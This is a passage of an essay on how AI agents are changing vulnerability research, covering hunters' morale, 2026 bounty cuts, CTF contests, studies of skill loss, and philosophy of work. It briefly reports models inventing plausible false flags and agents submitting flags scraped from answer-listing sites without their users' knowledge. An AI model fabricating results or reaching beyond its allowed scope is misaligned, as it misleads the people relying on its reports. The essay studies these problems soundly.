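Dhakal considers going back to working by hand. People still play chess although machines play it better, but he points out that they don't ride horses to work. Chess is worth playing because of the people in it, whereas a flawed system is equally vulnerable whoever finds the flaw. Anyone who loves the old process can keep using it, but they will probably lose the race to report the flaw. Bounty programmes pay only the first finder, so a hunter who prefers to read the code herself may have to give up income.

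The security company Wordfence pays bounties for flaws in software for WordPress, a program that runs many websites. Its *The Increasing Role of AI in Vulnerability Research* (2026) reports that the share of submissions made with some AI help rose from 16% in late November 2025 to about 66% in spring 2026. Hunters disclosed their own use of AI, so some of the rise may come from greater willingness to admit it.

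Dhakal thought he could move forward by building better systems around the models or by doing research that goes beyond single bugs, such as discovering a new kind of vulnerability. He tried both, building a tool that automates WordPress research and publishing a research paper, and writes that this brought back some of the joy that had been wearing off. By the end of the essay he calls the change a once-in-a-lifetime opportunity, though he says he went through the five stages of grief first.

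This is one man's account, so it can't show how common this kind of loss is, and new projects are often enjoyable for a while because they are new. Still, the essay is good evidence that the loss happens, because he had no obvious reason to play down his enjoyment of tools that were making him more successful.

A Carnegie Mellon professor describes something similar in *What happens to research when AI starts solving problems*, a post on the blog of Bugcrowd, another bounty platform. He writes that many researchers, including himself, built their reputations and part of their identity on being good at finding bugs. He calls the change bittersweet and thinks it is hardest for people who have been in the field longest. He thinks researchers' work will be different but no smaller. Like Dhakal, he wants them to move on from single bugs to whole classes of them, and he also wants them to study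 which flaws agents consistently miss, and why.

### The parts that people were glad to lose

Ptacek loves tricking programs into doing unexpected things, but he thinks researchers only tolerate the jigsaw-like work that took up most of their time. He compares learning how computers draw fonts to organic chemistry, which future doctors must learn for an exam and may never use again. He jokes that in 2025 the firms that develop and sell top exploits got them by keeping young Europeans awake on stimulants for four days to study how browsers store style sheets. Agents can do this kind of study without tiring.

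However, agents take over more than the dull parts of the work. Ptacek had imagined them analysing programs with sophisticated tools, which he considers the exciting side of security research. Carlini's simple scripts used no such tools, and Ptacek remarks that they skipped "all the fun bits".

Other practitioners are more enthusiastic. In *On LLMs and vulnerability research*, the researcher devansh says he now spends less time digging through boring paths in the code and more time deciding which paths deserve attention. Dhakal describes much the same digging as the most exciting part of his old job, so whether automating it is a loss depends partly on the person.

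In *The Agentic Hacking Era*, Thacker (2026) writes that he had hacked mainly with a coding agent for a couple of months and that the results were "stupid good". In *Why I Trust Codex More Than Claude Code for Vulnerability Research*, Lusk (2026) calls Claude Code "genuinely fun to work with".

Thacker's and Lusk's accounts are consistent with Dhakal's. Thacker praises the results, and Dhakal's results improved too. Lusk spent months building security tools with agents, and building a tool is one of the things that cheered Dhakal up. Lusk prefers a different agent for finding vulnerabilities and deciding whether they are real, because he trusts it more. Neither Thacker nor Lusk says that confirming an agent's discovery is as exciting as making one.

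Automation's effect on fellowship among hunters is unclear. *Inside The Mind of a Hacker*, an article on Bugcrowd's 2026 survey of more than 2,000 researchers, reports that AI use and hunting in teams have both increased. But agents can also reduce the need for a partner. In *The Cybernetic Teammate*, an experiment with 791 professionals at the consumer goods company Procter & Gamble, individuals who worked with AI performed as well as teams without it. Hunters who team up mainly for company may still do so.

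### What experiments show about enjoyment

In four experiments published in *Scientific Reports* in 2025, Suqing Wu and colleagues had about 3,500 people do ordinary office tasks, such as drafting an email or writing a performance review. Some used ChatGPT for the first task and did the second without it, while others did both unaided. Braun (2025) reports in *AI can immediately boost worker productivity* that intrinsic motivation (wanting to do a task for its own sake) fell by 11% and boredom rose by 20% once people went back to working without AI. The researchers think that people felt less connected to work when they weren't fully in charge of the result.

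The drop came when people stopped using AI, whereas Dhakal complains about working with it, so the experiments fit his experience only loosely. They are more relevant to a hunter who uses agents all week and reads code by hand at the weekend, and they suggest she might find that reading duller than she used to. But writing one email with ChatGPT is very different from giving up a skill after years of practice. The averages also don't show whether most people felt slightly more bored or a few felt much more bored.

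A second experiment resembles Dhakal's job more closely. Hosanagar and Ahn (2026), in *Designing human and generative AI collaboration*, had 285 students write a 1,000-word story without AI on one day and another with ChatGPT the next. They randomly assigned each student to one of three ways of working on the second day:

- **Confirmation.** The AI came up with the idea, made the outline, wrote the draft and edited it. The student could only accept or reject its work.
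- **Human ideas.** The student came up with the idea and the outline, then the AI drafted and edited.
- **Partnership.** The student and the AI worked together at every stage.

All three groups took about the same time, but the confirmation group was less satisfied with the process than the other two. On the first day, its members rated the flexibility of writing without AI at 5.1 out of 7, and they later rated the flexibility of their new way of working at 4.3. Hosanagar and Ahn found that the difference between this drop and the changes in the other groups was small enough to be due to chance.

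Students in the confirmation group also expressed less pride in their stories when they wrote about the experience afterwards. One felt "super removed from the content of the story". The students who had written the best stories unaided did worse under this arrangement than under the other two.

Dhakal is in much the same position when an agent finds a flaw and he only confirms it. When he designs a tool, the idea is his and the agent does the searching, as in the second group. The experiment may explain why his new projects were more satisfying. Hosanagar and Ahn expect this effect to last as models improve, because people want to use their own judgement and feel that the work is theirs.

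Hosanagar and Ahn also warn against applying the results to other fields, including software development and research. Their students used an old model and had strict instructions not to add ideas, while a hunter can overrule her agent. Unlike a story, an exploit either works or it doesn't, and some people may enjoy a successful attack whoever wrote it. Hosanagar and Ahn think confirmation may suit routine tasks that nobody enjoys, which would include many of Ptacek's jigsaw puzzles.

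AI can increase motivation too. *Effects of generative artificial intelligence on students' learning motivation* cites studies in which students of programming and foreign languages became more motivated when they used AI, apparently because they felt more capable and in control. A beginner who keeps getting stuck may enjoy hunting more with an agent's help, while an expert loses the part she was good at. None of these experiments tested vulnerability hunters, so for now the evidence about their enjoyment is their own accounts.

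### Bounties and incomes in 2026

Hunters' pay is easier to measure. Curl stopped paying bounties in January, and several larger programmes followed.

Computing's *Bug bounty platforms battle rise in AI-slop reports* says that the software company Nextcloud paused its bounties in April because of low-quality reports. The Internet Bug Bounty, a fund on HackerOne that uses donations to reward people who find flaws in shared open-source software, paused in the spring and then cut its rewards. Antipov's *ИИ уничтожил Bug Bounty. Даже Intel перестала платить за найденные уязвимости* (2026) reports that the fund's payment for a critical flaw fell from $9,250 to $2,257, and for a medium one from $1,843 to $297. Node.js, a tool for running JavaScript on servers, had relied on the fund since 2016 and also stopped paying bounties, according to its *Security Bug Bounty Program Paused Due to Loss of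 Funding*.

In September the chip maker Intel ended a programme that paid up to $100,000 for a flaw in its hardware. It still accepts reports, but now offers only public credit and a promise of legal safety. In October Google suspended its bounties for open-source software, which had paid up to $31,337. Garland (2026), in *Google's Open-Source Bug Bounty Program Has A Big AI Problem*, says the vast majority of the automated reports Google received were invalid. Google's other programmes stayed open, and it promised an update in early 2027.

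AI may not have caused every cut. Intel gave no reason, and HackerOne didn't name AI as the only cause of the changes to the Internet Bug Bounty.

GitHub, which hosts much of the world's open-source code, kept paying but split its programme in two. GitHub (2026) lists the payment amounts that took effect on July 27.

| Severity | Public programme | Invited researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Low | $250 | $1,000 |
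| Medium | $2,000 | $7,500 |
| High | $5,000 | $20,000 |
| Critical | $10,000 | $30,000 or more |

The Hacker News' *GitHub Cuts Public Bug Bounty Payouts, Moves Top Rewards to VIP Tier* (2026) notes that GitHub's public bounties are now at most half their previous amounts. A hunter can qualify for an invitation to the VIP tier with one critical finding, two high ones, four medium ones or seven low ones. A newcomer who qualifies with four medium flaws earns $8,000, while an invited researcher would earn $30,000 for the same four. Until their record on HackerOne is good enough, people can submit only a few reports, up to four at first.

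Despite these cuts, total payments rose. HackerOne (2026) says hunters on its platform earned $89.1 million between July 2025 and June 2026, up from the $81 million reported a year earlier in its *Hacker-Powered Security Report 2025* (2025). Google lowered some rewards for flaws in Chrome and raised some for Android. It still expected its total payments in 2026 to exceed the record $17.1 million it paid in 2025, according to Security Affairs' *Google Revamps Bug Bounty Programs*.

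But reports increased much faster than payments. Antipov writes that reports to HackerOne grew by 76% in the year to March 2026, while about the same share were useful. HackerOne's payments grew by about 10% over roughly the same period, and by 26% from the first half of 2025 to the first half of 2026. The average payment per report therefore fell by about a third. A hunter whose agent helps her file twice as many valid reports could still earn more. Someone who works by hand at her old pace probably earns less, unless she specialises in flaws that agents miss.

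HackerOne's chief executive, Kara Sprague, also says that the gains are uneven. In *AI Won't Make Bug Bounty Hunters Obsolete. It Makes Them Indispensable* (Sprague, 2026), she argues that payments would be falling if AI were pushing people out, but accepts that easy findings now pay less. In an interview, *What human hackers still do better than AI, according to HackerOne's CEO* (Zorz, 2026), she says that 68% of the researchers HackerOne surveyed said AI had pushed them towards more complex bugs with higher bounties. She thinks people are still better at finding flaws that depend on how a business works, such as a refund process that customers can abuse.

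Sprague has a commercial reason to say that companies still need people, since HackerOne's listing on AWS, Amazon's cloud service, offers subscribers access to its community of researchers. Her payment figures don't prove her point, because a platform can pay out more while fewer people share the money, and some of the money is now paid for flaws that agents found. The survey covered 408 active researchers, so it left out anyone who had already given up.

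Reputation now matters more for income than it did when Akgul and colleagues ran their surveys. GitHub pays proven researchers three or four times as much for the same flaw, and HackerOne now reads reports from people with good records first. Both policies are reasonable responses to a flood of bad reports, but newcomers earn less and wait longer as a result.

Lower bounties probably cost most hunters only a side income, because few earned a living from bounties even before agents arrived. Bounty figures don't measure what has happened to salaried researchers, such as those at Project Zero or at testing firms.

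### Will hand research come back?

In an essay, the company Root Evidence predicts that agents will eventually make vulnerability research rare and specialised again. It recalls that in the early 2000s, a small group of researchers found almost every website flaw by hand, with a browser and an occasional short script. Others learned and documented their techniques, then built them into tools. As each technique was automated, machines took over the easy flaws and people moved on to harder ones. Root Evidence expects that once agents have cleared out today's easy flaws, finding the rest will require curiosity, persistence and craft. It doubts that AI will invent new kinds of attack before people do.

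If this is right, the remaining researchers will get back the kind of work Dhakal misses. Ptacek finds some comfort in his friend's similar forecast that people will keep an advantage at the very top. Irregular's tests of GPT-6 Astra give both forecasts some support, since the model solved none of the "Elite" challenges.

But the pattern from the early 2000s may not repeat. The older tools could find only the kinds of flaw that somebody had built them to find, so people always had something to move on to. Agents don't have that limit, and Sprague herself won't say how long people will stay ahead even on flaws that depend on how a business works.

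Even if hand research returns, it may come too late for many of today's hunters. Root Evidence says nobody knows when that will happen, but its guess that clearing the backlog will take a decade or more suggests a long wait. The flaws that agents leave behind will also probably be too hard for most hunters of intermediate skill or lower, which is how about six in ten rated themselves in Akgul and colleagues' larger survey.

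## Do people still learn the skill when agents do the work?

If agents leave people only the hardest flaws, people still have to become skilled enough to find them. Hunters have usually learned on easier problems, many of them in capture-the-flag contests (CTFs), and agents now solve most of those problems quickly. Experiments in programming and mathematics suggest that people who let AI do their exercises learn less, while people who ask it for hints or explanations can still learn. The evidence that experts lose skills they already have is weaker.

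### CTFs as a ladder

In the most common kind of CTF, teams choose from a set of puzzles and earn points for each hidden string, or flag, that they retrieve. An easy puzzle might be a copy of Smallpix with the length check missing and a flag stored on its server.

*Announcing the Save CTFs Fund* (Debono, 2026) describes how CTF players improve. They attempt a puzzle, fail, and read an explanation by somebody who solved it. Later they write explanations for others, and some create puzzles. Most players are students, and the best can win money or a trip to a final. Debono works for OtterSec, a security company that says it exists because of CTFs.

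kabir.au's *The CTF scene is dead* (2026) argues that agents have broken this ladder. Its author started playing in 2021 and competed for one of the world's leading teams until the end of 2025. When GPT-4 came out, players could paste a medium-difficulty cryptography puzzle into ChatGPT and have the answer ten minutes later, but hard puzzles remained mostly out of reach. Claude Opus 4.5 then solved almost all the medium puzzles and some of the hard ones. A team could write a script that started an agent on every puzzle, wait an hour, and work on whatever was left. By May 2026, the author thought that results in open online contests depended heavily on how many agents a team could afford to run.

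The essay's argument about beginners is mostly about motivation, since they can still attempt the same puzzles. The author argues that the scoreboard helped keep them going, because they could see themselves solve more, place higher and join better teams. If AI-assisted teams fill the places above them, beginners who work by hand see little progress. They feel pressure to use AI before they have developed the instincts it replaces. The author advises them to use practice sites instead, where nobody gains much by cheating.

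The people who write puzzles lose motivation too. Some spend weeks on a puzzle they hope will teach players something, and then an agent solves it in minutes. Plaid CTF, which the author considers one of the best contests, has stopped running.

AI changed hacking contests in about a year. In early 2025, Anthropic (2025) entered Claude in several. It finished in the top 3% at picoCTF, a contest for students, but solved nothing at PlaidCTF or in the qualifying round for DEF CON, two of the hardest. Include Security's *CTFs in the AI Era* (2026) reports that at BSidesSF, an easy-to-medium contest in San Francisco, only one team came close to solving every challenge in 2025, while 16 teams solved them all in 2026. The top ten teams in 2026 had fully automated the work. The writer, who came fifth playing alone in 2025, estimated that the same performance without AI would have earned about 75th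 place in 2026.

The hardest contest finals still contain puzzles that agents can't solve, but teams usually have to qualify through easier rounds. The kabir.au essay points out that if agents determine who qualifies, fewer of the people who could solve the hardest puzzles will get to try them.

### What happened at picoCTF

The largest body of data on CTF learners comes from picoCTF, which Carnegie Mellon University runs. *Skill or Shortcut?* (Kearns, Jones and colleagues, 2026) compares six years of its records. The 2026 contest had 14,286 participants in 2,978 teams, including 4,338 middle and high school students.

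| | 2021 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard puzzles solved by teams ranked 6th to 50th | 71% | 81% | 100% |
| Points between 1st and 50th place | 5,150 | 1,500 | 0 |
| Leading teams that finished within 24 hours | 0% | 0% | 18% |

The top fifty teams all solved every puzzle in 2026, so only speed separated them. One team finished the ten-day contest in under eight hours.

Kearns and colleagues also measured how long each hard puzzle went unsolved after the contest opened. The median was 5 minutes, compared with about 40 in the previous two years. This figure reflects only the fastest team on each puzzle, so it is weak evidence about a typical participant. But ordinary players also solved more hard puzzles. The average solve rate for these puzzles rose from between 5% and 7% to more than 18%, and nearly half of active first-time participants solved at least one, compared with 20% to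 26% in most earlier years.

The platform can't see what tools people use at home. Kearns and colleagues think AI is the most plausible main cause, and they considered three others:

- **Easier puzzles.** They say the difficulty stayed the same, and that similar puzzles had once taken days.
- **Leaked answers.** Leaks usually produce a late burst of solutions from lower-ranked teams, but in 2026 the leading teams solved new puzzles as soon as the contest opened.
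- **More talented players.** They would expect a stronger field to improve throughout, but returning players were less likely than before to move up the rankings.

The study's main evidence about learning is how people did when they returned for a second contest. Of the 800 who returned before AI tools were common, 84% improved their percentile, the share of the field they beat. Of the 3,824 whose second contest came after 2023, 41% did.

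Percentiles can't show that people have stopped learning, because a player's percentile also depends on how others perform. Suppose a player solves 10 puzzles in her first year and beats 60% of the field. She studies hard and solves 20 the next year. If everyone else performs as before, she might beat 85%. But if half the field has started using agents and solves 25 each, she can beat at most 50%, even though she has doubled her score.

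Nobody knows which returning players used AI, either. Heavy users may have learned less and fallen behind. But a player who refused to use AI and learned a lot could also have fallen behind, because her rivals had agents. Both explanations fit the 41%, though they have opposite implications for learning.

The groups also differ in other ways. The first covers only people who returned between 2021 and 2022, and the 2022 contest was unusual because it had an expanded beginner track. The second group is larger and probably includes more casual players. Kearns and colleagues accept that both the change in players and the stronger field contributed to the fall, but doubt that the stronger field alone explains a gap of 43 percentage points. To find out whether learning has suffered, researchers would have to test the same people, without AI, before and after a year of practice.

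### How players use AI during a contest

In *Understanding Human-AI Collaboration in Cybersecurity Competitions*, Tang, Janis and colleagues (2026) studied what players asked AI to do. They gave an assistant to 41 of the 95 people at a 24-hour university contest with 17 new puzzles, and analysed 2,299 messages.

Before the contest, 80% of the participants expected to work with the AI by trial and error, and 61% expected to refine solutions with it. Their most common approach turned out to be pasting in the whole puzzle and asking for a solution. Most had said they preferred to understand commands before running them, but participants typically ran what the AI suggested and pasted back the output within 23 seconds, and they rejected fewer than 1% of its commands. The person who wrote the puzzles read some of the logs and thought that players were acting as an interface between the AI and the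 computer.

Some of the weakest players repeatedly submitted the same puzzle, hoping for a better answer. Tang and colleagues call this "answer shopping", and it succeeded less often than their other attempts.

One complete beginner instead kept asking the assistant questions, applied the answers to the next step, and finished with the second-highest score among players with no experience. The participant said afterwards that the main difficulty had been not knowing what to ask.

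*Can AI Lower the Barrier to Cybersecurity?* (Schachner and Wachter, 2026) followed another beginner, one of its two researchers, for almost a year. She found that an agent made it easier to start because it gave her an overview of the work and suggested an order for doing it, but the study also raised concerns about dependence. Her account is informed, but it covers only one person's experience and can't show what usually happens.

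### How organisers have responded

Contest organisers have tried banning AI, separating the people who use it from those who don't, and changing the puzzles.

RITSEC, a university security club, banned the use of AI to solve puzzles at its 2026 contest. sylvie.fyi (2026), by the lead puzzle designer, explains how the organisers enforced the rule. Players could ask an AI general questions about a type of flaw, but they weren't allowed to give it the puzzle's files. Several puzzles would take a competent person 20 to 30 minutes and an AI almost no time. If a team solved one suspiciously fast, the organisers asked it to explain its solution. Honest teams did so enthusiastically and had opinions about the puzzle, while many others sent polished documents that an AI had obviously written.

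Most of the teams that the organisers caught had given themselves away by submitting false flags. A model that can't solve a puzzle may invent a flag that fits the theme, and these players hadn't checked how the model got its answer.

The organisers disqualified just over 100 of about 800 teams. Thirty-six of the world's top 50 teams took part, and the organisers disqualified 28 of those. About 20 teams appealed, and one succeeded. The organisers checked only the upper part of the scoreboard, so they probably missed many others. Some members of disqualified teams had followed the rules and didn't know that a teammate was cheating. Staff from Anthropic and Z.ai had also entered teams, and Anthropic later promised safeguards to prevent a repeat.

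The ban caught many people, but enforcing it depended heavily on cheaters being careless. A player who reads the model's reasoning before submitting a flag is much harder to catch. The organiser doesn't know whether the same detection methods will still work six months later.

KalmarCTF let teams that made little use of AI say so and appear on a separate scoreboard. It carried no prizes, so teams had little reason to lie, and players mostly praised the idea. Such a scoreboard could give beginners back the visible progress that the kabir.au essay says they have lost, at least among people who are honest about their methods.

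Xi, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *AI In Cybersecurity Education*, studied contests that allow AI. They recommend separate tracks, scoring rules that account for how independently the AI worked, and evidence for each solution.

OtterSec's Save CTFs Fund offers $100,000 for new contest formats. Debono thinks the underlying problem is that a team either solves a Jeopardy-style puzzle or doesn't. Once agents can solve it, the remaining differences between teams depend on luck and spending. He wants puzzles in which some solutions work better than others. In his trial, teams had to work out how a shooting game communicated with its server, then build cheats and bots to beat one another. Teams took different approaches, and he thought the ranking reflected their effort well. But he doesn't know how to adapt the idea to websites, cryptography or exploit writing, and players put some of their effort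 into gaming the contest's rules. OtterSec has not yet reported results from events the fund supported.

Carnegie Mellon is putting less weight on its global ranking. It is developing classroom contests, where people can see how their classmates work, and puzzles that require players to explain their method and its limits. It doesn't yet know whether these help people learn.

### Why the old skill might still matter

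The classic argument that people still need to learn a skill when machines can do the work comes from factories. In *Ironies of Automation*, Bainbridge (1983) observed that designers automate the routine parts of an industrial process and leave a person to deal with abnormal conditions. The operator is then responsible for the hardest situations but gets little practice, because the machine handles the easy ones.

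The first operators of an automated system can cope because they used to run the process by hand. Bainbridge worried that such systems were "riding on their skills, which later generations of operators cannot be expected to have". Happe and colleagues apply this warning to security work. Ananda Dhakal can recognise when a model has cheated partly because he spent years hunting for flaws himself. A newcomer who has only checked agents' findings may miss the cheating.

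The comparison with factories is imperfect because an operator may have minutes to prevent an accident, while a hunter can usually spend a day on a doubtful report. A computer can also confirm some results without much human skill, such as that a photograph crashes Smallpix. Bainbridge's argument applies more directly to a company that is under attack and can't trust its agents, or to results that no automatic test can check.

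The argument also depends on two separate claims. One is that newcomers don't learn a skill if a machine does the work, and the other is that experts lose a skill when they stop using it.

### Do newcomers learn less?

A randomised trial from an Anthropic research programme supports the first claim. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) asked 52 programmers to complete two tasks with Trio, a code library none of them had used. Half could ask an AI assistant for help, or even for complete solutions. Everyone then took a quiz without AI.

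According to Techzine's *AI coding tools hinder skill development, research shows*, people with the assistant averaged 50% on the quiz and those without it averaged 67%. Using AI didn't save a statistically significant amount of time, partly because some people spent up to 11 minutes interacting with the assistant. The largest difference was in debugging, which is finding out why code doesn't work. People without AI ran into more errors and had to solve them, which probably taught them how to debug.

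Shen and Tamkin watched recordings of the sessions and identified six ways in which people used the assistant.

| Approach | People | Average time | Quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had the AI write everything | 4 | 19.5 min | 39% |
| Started by asking questions, then handed over the work | 4 | 22 min | 35% |
| Kept asking the AI to fix or check the code | 4 | 31 min | 24% |
| Asked only about concepts and fixed their own errors | 7 | 22 min | 65% |
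| Asked for code together with explanations | 3 | 24 min | 68% |
| Had the AI write code, then asked questions about it | 2 | 24 min | 86% |

The groups are tiny. People also chose their own approach, so those who asked good questions may have been better learners anyway. But the pattern matches what Tang and colleagues saw at the university contest.

The trial used an older model, GPT-4o, through a chat window. Shen and Tamkin expect agents to reduce learning more, because people using them don't have to work out what to ask. The quiz came straight after the tasks, so it can't show whether the difference lasts.

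The researchers had trouble keeping AI out of the comparison group too. In an early pilot, 35% of the people told not to use AI used it anyway. About 25% still did after a stricter warning, so the researchers switched to a platform that let them record screens. These paid volunteers broke the rule even though nothing depended on their scores, so it is not surprising that CTF players break it when there is a prize.

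Other experiments also suggest that the type of help matters. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (Yao, 2026) summarises a trial in high school mathematics. Students with ordinary ChatGPT got 48% higher grades in practice but 17% lower grades in an exam without it. A version that gave hints instead of answers also raised practice grades, without lowering exam grades. In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), people solved logic puzzles alone, then with AI available, then alone again. Those who had asked for help did worse in the last round, and people asked more often when they had to give up less to get it.

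Yao's own study covers years instead of hours, following 10,419 users of Codeforces, a site for programming practice and contests, from 2018 to 2025. Yao couldn't see who used AI, so he treated more puzzles solved at the first attempt and fewer quick corrections as signs of it. After ChatGPT's release, users with stronger signs of AI use improved slightly more slowly, with rating gains about 6% below average.

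But Yao found no clear link between the pattern and slower improvement among people who also took part in two elite programming contests that ban AI and supervise players in person. In one of the contests, recent entrants whose practice had shifted most towards the pattern even tended to be on higher-scoring teams. Yao's explanation is that the qualifying rounds admit people who use AI to practise more and exclude those who use it to avoid practice. However, a player who is simply getting better will also solve more puzzles at the first attempt, so the records may partly measure skill.

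Chess is a more encouraging example. Yao cites research in which training with chess computers raised players' ratings by about 11 points a year, mostly among weaker players. The kabir.au essay agrees that computers have enriched chess but notes that players can't use them during games. A chess computer also plays the opponent's side, so the student still has to find her own moves, whereas an agent that solves a CTF puzzle does the student's work for her.

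### Do experts lose skills they already have?

The best-known evidence for the second claim comes from Polish doctors who search the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. Some of them began using AI that highlights suspicious areas on the screen. In 2025, Budzyń and colleagues reported in *The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology* on procedures that 19 of these specialists did without the AI. The specialists found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of these procedures before the AI was introduced and in 22.4% afterwards. The comparison covered 1,443 procedures, according to *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026).

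Six percentage points is a large drop in a test meant to prevent cancer. But this was a before-and-after comparison, so other changes at the clinics could have caused the drop. An expert quoted by Science Media Centre (2025) notes that the total number of procedures rose from 795 to 1,382 after the clinics introduced AI. Doctors may have missed more because they were busier. Sánchez treats the result as a signal that needs further testing.

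A Norwegian trial found no such loss. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 procedures before they had AI, while they used it, and after the researchers took it away. The figures show how often the doctors found a growth of at least 5 millimetres.

| | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
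|---|---|---|---|
| Less experienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

AI helped the less experienced doctors while they had it. After adjusting for differences between patients, Pedersen and colleagues found that neither group was clearly better or worse afterwards than at the start. The trial was small, and some of the less experienced doctors did only a few procedures in the last stage, so it could have missed a moderate effect. In *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025) found that doctors who had trained with AI later did better on measures of quality, but the study included only six people.

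So it is unsettled whether experts lose their skill, even in the profession with the best evidence. These results also may not apply to hunters, because the doctors still guided the instrument and examined the whole bowel themselves, while an agent can do a hunter's entire job. A hunter who hands over all the reading might lose more skill than the doctors did, but nobody has measured this. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) describes a similar problem with studying learning in general. Experiments that measure what people learn cover few people, and records of AI use, which cover huge numbers, don't show what anyone learned.

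### The missing first jobs

People who want to learn by doing still need someone to give them the work. Happe and colleagues warn that if AI takes over basic scans, alert sorting and log reading, the industry will lose the jobs in which its future experts train. They cite an estimate that the world already needs 4.7 million more security workers. Experts and jobs for beginners can be scarce at the same time, because a company that needs someone to supervise agents may not want to spend years training that person.

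Yao describes research on a similar change in surgery. Surgical robots let the senior surgeon control the whole operation, so trainees had less to do and the approved ways of learning stopped working. Some trainees developed other ways to practise, but others didn't.

Junior staff don't all respond to AI in the same way either. In another trial that Yao cites, patent lawyers worked with or without AI for three months and then did a task without it. Senior lawyers who had used AI did better than the comparison group. Junior lawyers showed no average gain, but more of them did either very well or very badly. AI may have helped some learn faster while others relied on it instead of learning. If so, a company can't tell which juniors are learning by looking only at their AI-assisted work.

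Capture-the-flag (CTF) results used to help employers identify promising beginners, but according to the kabir.au essay, they are becoming less useful for recruitment. Beginners may therefore have fewer ways to prove what they can do, as well as fewer easy tasks to learn from.

### Are the necessary skills changing?

Some developers say AI lets them learn things they couldn't have learned before. Choudhuri (2026), in *To Boldly Go Where No One Has Gone Before*, reports a survey of 331 developers at Microsoft. While 45% described doing familiar work faster, about 37% described doing work that had been beyond them, and 12% had taken on new kinds of work, such as directing agents. They described learning new skills and writing down things they had known only from experience, so that the AI could use them. These are people's own impressions, and Microsoft sells AI programming tools, but the responses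 are based on everyday work instead of a one-hour test.

The university contest gives this view some support. Of the players who knew little about CTFs but a lot about AI, 64% reached middling or high scores. Players with AI experience gave the assistant more useful instructions and succeeded in 62% of their tasks, compared with 27% for the others. Using AI well is evidently a skill that can make up for some missing knowledge. Still, the highest scorers knew both subjects. They could tell the assistant what they suspected and which results mattered, while less knowledgeable players followed its mistaken suggestions on the harder puzzles.

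Choudhuri sees the same main difficulty. AI can now do skilled work faster than it can reliably judge that work, so developers have to judge it themselves.

### What supervising an agent still takes

At picoCTF in 2026, some players didn't look at the answers their agents submitted. The agents had found websites that supposedly listed the contest's flags, and had copied and submitted false ones. The players hadn't known where their agents were looking. When the organisers disqualified them, some protested that they hadn't meant to cheat, and some asked the university to get the websites taken down.

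Kearns and colleagues conclude that supervisors must be able to state what an agent should do, limit what it may do, understand its results and notice when it has failed. A person can learn to set limits without being able to write an exploit. Blocking every website except the contest's own would have prevented the false flags, and doing so requires only ordinary knowledge of networks.

Understanding results takes more expertise. Include Security explains that a flag is either right or wrong, but whether a finding from a professional test is right depends on what the system is for. For example, if the owner of a Smallpix album meant it to be public, it isn't a flaw that anybody can open it. Supervisors also have to judge how serious a real flaw is, explain it to the client and keep the agent away from systems the client doesn't own.

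Checking a repair probably requires the most knowledge of code, because the supervisor has to look for other ways to trigger the same bug. That is close to debugging, the skill where Shen and Tamkin found the largest loss. A second agent can help by attacking the patch, but a person still has to decide when the two agents have searched enough.

People can arrange their work so that they keep learning these skills. A beginner could attempt each puzzle alone before asking for a hint, and have the agent explain its solution before moving on. Yao's results are consistent with letting people use AI while they practice and occasionally testing them without it. Learning this way takes longer than letting an agent finish the job, so employers would have to pay for some work that an agent could do faster.

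Nobody knows how much practice by hand someone needs to supervise agents. Researchers could find out by giving the same agent-written reports and patches, some of them wrong, to people who learned to find vulnerabilities by hand and people who learned with agents. If both groups caught the same mistakes, much of the training by hand would be unnecessary for supervision.

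## Is the value of the work to practitioners a reason to leave it to people?

If people who learned to hunt for flaws by hand catch mistakes that others miss, defenders should keep some of the work for people, whether or not anybody enjoys it. This is an argument about safety, because losing the skill would leave software less well defended later. Practitioners may lose income when agents take over, which is a question of fairness. Many also object that hunting for flaws is worth doing for its own sake.

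These arguments call for different remedies. Practice on old flaws might preserve the skill even if agents did all the live work, and money could make up for lost bounties. If the Smallpix hunter kept all her skill and income while agents did the hunting, anything she still lost would have to be the activity itself. The question is how much that loss should count against the safety of people who use the software.

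### What a hunter could lose

MacIntyre (1981), in *The Nature of the Virtues*, imagines teaching chess to a clever seven-year-old who only wants candy. The child gets 50 cents' worth for playing and another 50 for winning, so has every reason to cheat if nobody will notice. In time, though, the child may come to care about the analytical skill and strategic imagination that chess demands, and cheating would then hurt only the child.

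MacIntyre calls money and fame external goods because there are always other ways to get them. Internal goods are available only to people who take part in a particular kind of activity. He calls such an activity a practice if it is complex and cooperative and has standards of excellence that its members keep extending. He counts farming and architecture as practices, but not planting turnips or laying bricks. Running somebody else's scanner probably isn't a practice, but vulnerability research probably is, because researchers study one another's techniques, build on them and have firm views about what makes an exploit good.

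If a bug hunter wants only the bounty, she loses nothing by having an agent find flaws for her. But if she has come to love working out how a program fits together, the agent can't give her the experience of finding the flaw herself.

MacIntyre thinks portrait painting has two internal goods: excellent portraits, and the good of living as a painter. In security, agents can separate the two by producing an excellent exploit without anyone living as a vulnerability hunter. MacIntyre also argues that only people with experience of a practice can judge its internal goods, so a manager who has never spent a week reading code is badly placed to tell a hunter that she has lost nothing. Her experience makes her a good judge of what the work gives her, but it doesn't entitle her to decide how much risk other people should bear for it.

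Gheaus and Herzog, in *The goods of work (other than money!)*, base their argument on what people want from work, not on a theory of practices. Besides pay, people want their jobs to let them achieve excellence, contribute to society, belong to a community and gain recognition. Vulnerability research can provide all four, though a job can provide one without the others, as when a lonely gravedigger contributes to society without company or praise. Gheaus and Herzog think access to these goods is a matter of justice, because money can't buy them and most people have to spend so much time at work that they have little chance of finding them elsewhere.

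The hunter can also claim that finding a flaw is an achievement. Bradford (2016), in *Featured Philosop-her*, defines an achievement as a difficult process, carried out competently, that ends in some product. The product needn't be useful. Standing on top of Everest has no value in itself, but climbing there is a great achievement and taking a helicopter is not. Bradford thinks difficulty matters because overcoming it exercises the will, one of the capacities whose development makes a human life go well. Competence adds value, in Bradford's view, because it exercises reason.

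On this theory, finding a flaw by hand is still an achievement now that agents exist, just as climbing Everest was still one after helicopters existed. It is harder to say whether finding a flaw with an agent counts. *Not Always Worth the Effort* (2019) objects that Bradford concentrates too much on the will, and proposes that an achievement can fully exercise other human capacities instead. On that view, an expert who quickly sees where an agent should look may achieve a lot with little effort.

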